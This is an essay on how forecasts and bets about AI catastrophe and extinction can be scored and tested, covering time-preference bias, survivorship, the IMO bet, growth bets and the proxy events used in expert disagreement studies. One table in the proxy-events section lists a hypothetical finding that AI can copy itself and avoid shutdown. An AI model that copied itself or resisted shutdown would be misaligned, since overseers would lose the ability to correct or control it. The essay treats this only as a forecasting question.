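Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that this encourages impatient people to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of an early disaster and a 10% chance of a late one. A payment after an early disaster is worth (1 + k) times as much to her as a payment at the deadline. Under Brier's rule, her best report is

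(0.30 + 0.20k) / (1 + 0.20k).

If she is perfectly patient, k is 0 and she should report 30%. She should report 33% if k is 0.25, and 42% if early money is worth twice as much to her. A bad forecast costs her more if the disaster comes early, so she protects herself by reporting a higher probability.

Impatience also affects forecasts of timing. Suppose someone is certain that AGI will arrive in the next ten years and thinks it equally likely to arrive at any time in that period. If they discount later rewards at a continuous rate of 10% a year and receive their score when AGI arrives, the paper's formula implies that they do best by reporting a forecast with a median of 3.8 years, even though the median of their actual belief is five years.

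The opposite happens when an event can be ruled out early but confirmed only at the deadline. One example is whether the world will avoid a major AI disaster until 2050. An impatient forecaster should report too low a probability that it will. When a question can be resolved early either way, the direction of the bias depends on which outcome the forecaster thinks is more likely to come early.

### How large is the effect?

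Hoga and Lehmann looked for this bias in forecasts on Metaculus, which awards points when a question is settled. They used 775 questions about events with fixed dates, such as elections, and 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Their main analysis covered 202 people who had made many forecasts of both kinds, and compared each person's forecasts across the two, adjusting for differences in topic.

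The table shows the average forecasts implied by the fitted equation. For example, for events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 36.4% if the event could happen early and 32.9% if its date was fixed.

| How often the events happened | Average forecast, fixed date | Average forecast, could happen early |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
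| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |

The gap is large for likely events but almost disappears for unlikely ones. A straight line may fit badly at the extremes, but these data give little reason to think that impatience greatly inflates forecasts of around 5%. Small probabilities were too high on both kinds of questions.

Impatience may not explain the whole gap either. To move a forecast from 32.9% to 36.4%, payments after the event would have to be worth about 17% more, on average, than payments at the deadline. Half of the forecasts were on questions that settled within 118 days. If early points arrived 118 days sooner, a 17% difference would mean that forecasters discounted the future at about 60% a year, which seems high for points on a website.

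People might instead overestimate how often things change before a deadline. Hoga and Lehmann recognize that a mental bias could produce the same pattern, but think it unlikely because forecasts were too low on questions that could only be ruled out early. But expecting too much change would also make those forecasts too low. Someone with this bias will overestimate the chance that a president resigns and underestimate the chance that the president serves a full term. A controlled experiment that varied only the date of payment could separate the two explanations.

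### Does this apply to AI catastrophes?

Hoga and Lehmann expect a larger bias on long-term questions, because an early reward can arrive decades before a late one. For a catastrophe that leaves people alive to collect, we can estimate the size of the bias with the earlier formula for the best report, wp/(wp + 1 − p), where w is the relative value of a reward after the catastrophe.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of a major AI disaster by the end of 2050, and that it is equally likely to come at any time before then. If she discounts rewards by 5% a year, w is about 1.9 and her best report is 66%. If the disaster would also make money half as useful to her, w falls to 0.95 and the two distortions almost cancel out, making her best report 49%.

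Reputation can have the same effect as money. Someone who warns of an AI disaster by 2050 could become famous if one happens next year, while someone who says there won't be one has to wait until 2050 for credit. People who care about their reputations therefore have a reason to overstate the risk of disasters that humanity would survive.

For extinction, w is zero however impatient the forecaster is, so the best report is still 0%. Impatience can lead forecasters to exaggerate the risk of extinction only if they expect to benefit before it happens, for example from the attention their forecast gets.

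Hoga and Lehmann discuss four ways to correct for impatience, none of them perfect. Organizers could pay more for later results, but they would need to know how impatient each forecaster is. They could adjust the forecasts afterward, but they would need to know how much forecasters exaggerate. They could offer no rewards, but forecasters would still care about their reputations and might put in less effort. Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date, and to pay everyone on that date even if the answer becomes clear sooner. Asking about several dates would show when forecasters expect the event.

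That would work well for a disaster in the next few years that leaves people alive, but a reward would still be worthless after extinction. Reciprocal scoring avoids both problems because everyone receives the payment on the same day, whatever happens later. However, if the reference group's forecasts are biased, reciprocal scoring pays everyone else to repeat the bias.

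## How can the stated probabilities be tested?

An honest forecast of extinction can still be badly wrong. The simplest test is to wait until the forecast's deadline and see whether humanity has survived.

### What would survival show?

Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that humanity would be extinct before he had to repay Grilo in January 2028, while Grilo thought there was almost no chance. If people are still alive then, the evidence will favor Grilo by two to one, because he gave that outcome about twice the probability Colbourn did. Someone who had thought the two were equally likely to be right should then give Grilo's view a two in three chance.

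If a pessimist gives extinction a probability of p, survival is evidence in favor of someone who gave it a probability near zero, by a ratio of 1/(1 − p) to one. The table also shows how many independent tests of the same kind would bring the evidence to 100 to one.

| Pessimist's probability of extinction by the deadline | Survival favors the optimist by | Tests needed to reach 100 to one |
|---|---|---|
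| 1% | 1.01 to one | 459 |
| 5% | 1.05 to one | 90 |
| 10% | 1.11 to one | 44 |
| 50% | 2 to one | 7 |
| 90% | 10 to one | 2 |

Waiting to see whether humanity survives can discredit only extreme forecasts. If humanity is alive in 2036, that will be very weak evidence against Hubinger's 10%. Survival to 2100 would favor the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI over the AI experts' 3% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 to one.

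Seven tests of a 50% forecast would be enough if they were independent, but it's hard to see how they could be. Seven pessimists who bet on the same date provide only one test, because the same event settles all their bets. One pessimist who bets on seven successive dates may not provide much more evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the first superhuman AI will kill everyone immediately, and a 50% chance that no AI ever will. If humanity survives that AI, she should stop worrying, and surviving the later dates adds no evidence against her forecast. She gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving all seven dates, so even seven survivals favor the optimist by only two to one.

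A stated probability of doom can also combine two beliefs, and survival may test only one of them. Colbourn's 50% combined a view about when AGI would arrive with a 90% chance that it would bring doom. If nobody has built AGI by January 2028, he will have been wrong about the date, but the 90% will remain untested.

### Only survivors can check

Apart from a few odd cases, such as people hiding in mines, everyone who looks up the result of Caplan's survival bets in 2030 will find that he won. Imagine 100 planets like ours, each with a Caplan who bets on survival and a Yudkowsky who bets on extinction. About 50 of the Caplans get credit for a correct prediction if the risk of extinction is 50%, and about 99 do if it is 1%. None of the Yudkowskys gets credit in either case.

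Metaculus once described Caplan's public list of wagers as an unbroken winning streak of nearly two decades. Losing another kind of bet could end the streak, but a bet against human extinction could only extend it and help his reputation, because no one would be alive to record a loss.

The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that our survival is evidence about the danger, though some people argue that it isn't, because we could never have observed anything else. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. In the same way, people who find themselves alive in 2028 have some reason to think the danger was smaller than Colbourn believed. But survival favors Grilo by two to one at most, so it wouldn't settle much whichever side is right.

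### A bet on the mathematical olympiad

A proxy bet avoids the selection problem if people will be alive to see either result. The best-known such bet between two people worried about AI ended in 2025.

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had been arguing about how AI would develop. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI could win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded their final predictions as 8% for himself and 16% for Yudkowsky.

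Yudkowsky and Christiano staked "epistemic credit" instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, doubling his weight relative to Christiano's, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%, a ratio of 1.10.

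Christiano later wrote on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would concede if an AI built before July 15, 2025 fully solved enough problems within the contest's time limits. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) reports that an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level in July 2025 under the same rules as the human contestants. Willison (2025) notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google model solved the same five of the six problems and got the same score, 35 out of 42.

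Yudkowsky therefore won, but the result is little evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, but that forecast is only about when powerful AI will arrive. He also thought others could reasonably decide not to change their minds much, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought very carefully about the olympiad.

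Luck also affected the result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the 2025 contest had only one hard problem instead of the usual two. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems as easy as that year's first five. If the problems had been harder, the same models might have missed gold, and Christiano would have received the credit.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make a bold prediction of his own. Christiano reported that they couldn't find any "clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days". In the comments, he offered to bet that there was more than a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could win before 2045 only if the world seemed likely to end before four such years could pass, which would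 leave him almost no time to use his winnings.

### The bets that are still open

Most of the other large proxy bets are about economic growth. Caplan has made one with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and two with Matthew Barnett, who has studied AI trends at Epoch AI. The first person in each row of the table bets on dramatic change, and the stakes are listed in the same order.

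| Bettors | What has to happen | Deadline | Stakes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim v. Grilo | US unemployment averages over 8% in 2027 | End of 2027 | $1,000 v. $2,000 | 33% |
| Barnett v. Caplan | An AI gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six latest midterm exams | January 2029 | $500 v. $500 | 50% |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen v. Moll and Ho | US output per person rises by 15% within a year | End of 2033 | $60,000 v. $240,000 | 20% |
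| Barnett v. Sanders | World output or energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% | January 2043 | $1,000 v. $4,000 | 20% |
| Barnett v. Caplan | World output exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% | January 2043 | $500 v. $2,000 | 20% |
| Karnofsky v. Caplan | World output reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it | End of 2044 | $1,000 v. $5,000 | 17% |

Karnofsky's bet comes closest to covering a catastrophe. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan writes that Karnofsky thinks AI will change the economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad. Output would have to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. Karnofsky would win the same $5,000 from a boom or a collapse, so we can't infer from the terms how likely he thinks a collapse is. If either of them dies before the bet is settled, neither side pays,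 so the bet can't reward anyone for predicting extinction.

Barnett and Caplan partly solved the problem that money may be worth less after a boom. They set their stakes in shares, at July 2023 prices, because $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett was right, as Caplan explains in *Explosive Growth Bet*. The newest bet, described in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), adjusts the stakes only for consumer prices. Its terms measure growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession won't count, and they exclude AI systems from the population even if official statistics someday include them. Nobody has put money in escrow. If MacAskill wins, Moll's $40,000 will go to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks.

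The exam bet shows how fast a bettor's opinion of AI can change. ChatGPT had got a D on one of Caplan's economics midterms, and Caplan's *AI Bet!* records that Barnett paid his $500 in advance in January 2023. Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, which would have been the fourth-best result in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted to surprise and "no small dismay", and by that July he thought he would probably lose. In 2026 he made a second bet that AI wouldn't end the world, which is consistent with his change of mind about the exams because an AI can be good at economics exams without being likely to cause a catastrophe.

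Barnett has changed his mind too. In 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of several AI milestones would occur by January 2026, according to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. One milestone was a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. One of the pair later conceded on Manifold that his timelines had been too long. Barnett now bets on extremely fast growth, and Caplan describes him as an optimist about AI. Yudkowsky also bet on faster progress, against Christiano, but he expects AI to end in disaster.

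Other bets may be decided by events unrelated to AI. David Manheim's reasons for betting on high unemployment included both short AI timelines and pessimism about US economic policy under Trump. In the comments on Grilo (2025), *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, he added that the bet was a hedge, since the money would be worth more to him if he was right. He thought the odds were close to fair and mainly wanted his views on record. His comment suggests his probability was near 33%, whereas the terms alone show only that it was probably above that. One reader objected that people learn more from bets if both sides insist on terms they consider very profitable.

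In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered a broader bet to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. DeBoer would win if the US economy stayed within a long list of limits until February 14, 2029. For example, unemployment could be no higher than 18%, and no occupational category could lose half its jobs. zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, would take deBoer's side if the condition on occupational categories were dropped, because some categories are so small that losing half their jobs wouldn't be remarkable. Traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave deBoer a 61% chance under the original terms. Much of the other 39% could reflect the chance that one small category loses half its jobs.

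### From a proxy to a probability of catastrophe

Let C be an existential catastrophe and E an earlier event, such as a year of explosive growth. The probability of catastrophe is

P(C) = P(C|E)P(E) + P(C|not E)P(not E),

where P(C|E) is the probability of C if E happens. Suppose Elena gives E a 30% chance. She thinks catastrophe has a 40% probability if E happens and 5% if it doesn't. Her overall probability is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7, or 15.5%.

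A bet on E can reveal only the 30%. The table compares Elena with two other people who would accept exactly the same odds.

| | P(E) | P(C) if E happens | P(C) if E doesn't happen | Overall P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 30% | 40% | 5% | 15.5% |
| Felix | 30% | 2% | 1% | 1.3% |
| Hana | 30% | 5% | 20% | 15.5% |

Felix is much less worried than Elena, but no bet on E would show it. Hana is as worried as Elena overall but would be less worried if E happened, perhaps because she thinks explosive growth can happen only if people have already learned to control advanced AI. If E happens, Elena's probability should rise to 40% and Hana's should fall to 5%, and neither will have reason to think the other was wrong about E.

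We could calculate the overall probability by asking the bettor for the two missing numbers, but nobody can test those numbers with a bet before the catastrophe. The bettor would again be answering questions about extinction with no money at stake.

A proxy bet works much better if both sides agree on how likely extinction is under each outcome of the bet. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, imagine that Alice puts the chance of AI extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the transformation will happen, which Alice thinks is 1% likely and Bob thinks is 44% likely. By 2030 they will know whether it has happened, and either way they will agree almost completely about the risk of extinction.

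### Which events would change people's minds?

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for such a proxy. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried experts. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

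A worried group and a skeptical group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stayed below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. During the project, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

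The participants then suggested earlier events that might change their minds, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. They estimated the probability of each event and the chance of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers used the other answers to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the event didn't happen. The table gives the medians for some of these events.

| Event | Worried group, if it happens | Worried group, if not | Skeptics, if it happens | Skeptics, if not |
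|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Respected AI alignment researchers change their minds | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| AI solves novel math problems | 20% | 24% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| US growth averages over 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
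| Growth exceeds 15% in a year before 2070 | 26% | 20% | 0.50% | 0.10% |

Different events would change the two sides' estimates of the risk. The worried group would be greatly reassured if leading alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, became less worried, but the median skeptic's estimate wouldn't change. Skeptics wanted to see demonstrations of dangerous behavior. A finding that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would have raised their median estimate tenfold, but they gave this only a 1% chance of happening by 2030, compared with the worried group's 25%.

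That finding was still one of the best shared tests. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about a twentieth. Several answers together might narrow it more, but nobody asked the participants how they would react to combinations of events.

These results suggest that bets on growth are a poor test of the stated probabilities. Faster US growth by 2030 would not change the median person's estimate of the risk in either group. Explosive growth by 2070 was the most informative event on the list for the worried group, but it hardly mattered to the skeptics. Even worried people may disagree about what it would mean. One of them wrote that a year of growth above 15% would probably mean that superintelligent AI existed and had not killed everyone within that year, so he would lower his estimate to about 25%.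 MacAskill's side could therefore win its bet with Moll while some pessimists lowered their estimates of the risk.

Each group had only 11 people, so the exact medians don't mean much, and a different selection of experts might have chosen other events. The institute has since tried another way of finding good questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build diagrams of linked events that would be informative about AI risk.

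The two groups also disagreed less about the distant future. For a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, the worried group's median probability was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450, a forecast that events before 2030 can do little to test.

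### Betting on a change of mind

People can also bet on future forecasts. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or higher, because those cases alone would raise their present estimate above 0.1%. More generally, a person with consistent beliefs should see at most a 1 in k chance that their estimate will ever reach k times its current value.

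Thomas Kwa, a reader of Grilo's post about unemployment, proposed a bet with these odds. He would stake $2 against Grilo's $98 that Grilo's estimate of the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2050 would at some point rise at least fiftyfold. Grilo should think this has at most a 2% chance of happening, so he should expect at least to break even. Kwa can expect a profit only if he thinks that Grilo's estimate is too low and that Grilo will come to recognize it. The same kind of bet would work for extinction from AI, and it could pay out while everyone was still alive, but Grilo could win by refusing to change his mind.

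Using a separate group's forecasts avoids this. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* announced in August 2026 that Alexander had won $250,000 in a bet about the origin of COVID-19. He had bet that two more years of evidence wouldn't shift polls of superforecasters toward a laboratory leak, so the bet could be settled without establishing where the virus came from. He had kept the terms secret to avoid biasing the result.

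The two sides in Rosenberg and colleagues' project could have made a similar bet. The median skeptic saw a 5% chance that superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk by 2030, and the median worried participant saw a 30% chance. If the worried side staked $15 against the skeptics' $85, it would expect to gain $15 and the skeptics would expect to gain $10. The bet would test which side better understands how superforecasters will react to new evidence. But like reciprocal scoring, it would reward the side that correctly predicted the superforecasters' opinion, even if that opinion was wrong.

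### Does a good record on AI carry over to extinction?

We could instead trust the people who have been right about other things. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly an attempt to test whether this works. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, on subjects including AI, climate technology and nuclear weapons.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the olympiad.

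| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of broad knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results come from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they aren't independent tests. If they were, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, and the results would favor the experts by about 65 to one. That would be far stronger evidence than humanity's survival could provide against a 50% forecast, but the real figure must be much lower.

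The experts may also have done better on AI because they expected faster change in general. On climate technology, where change was slow, experts were further off than superforecasters. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Different experts answered the AI and climate questions, but a general tendency to expect rapid change would make forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture.

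Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Yet a typical participant was less accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Neither formula could predict an unprecedented event such as extinction.

The institute also compared each forecaster's short-term accuracy with their views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so these results give little reason to prefer one side's estimate for 2100.

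This doesn't show that skill is irrelevant, because luck has a large effect on scores over 38 questions. Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time, and a worse one always says 60%. Under Brier's rule, the worse forecaster still gets the better score 31% of the time over 38 questions, and 14% of the time over 100. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) used a more realistic model and found that even 100 questions are too few to identify the best forecasters reliably. If luck affects the accuracy scores this much, it could hide a real link between accuracy and beliefs about extinction.

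Testing forecasters on more questions would reduce the effect of luck. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, because nobody can be calibrated on AGI directly. It also calls extending these methods to distant events an unsolved problem. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock likewise warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that good proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

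Calibration is difficult to apply to a single forecast because it describes a set of forecasts. Adding extinction to a researcher's record of several hundred forecasts would hardly change their measured calibration, whether or not extinction happened. We have to decide whether forecasting extinction is enough like forecasting benchmark scores for the record to carry over, and we can't use the record itself to decide this.

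We also can't test these probabilities by counting outcomes, because there is only one humanity to observe. We would need roughly 130 to 250 independent cases before the evidence typically favored one of the tournament's estimates, 3% or 0.38%, over the other by 100 to one.

The next large group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. For one of them, forecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave it 1% and experts 9%. If he does say so, that will be evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, because they thought it nine times as likely. But the experts also worried more than the superforecasters about what AGI would do, and Bostrom's statement won't show who was right about that.
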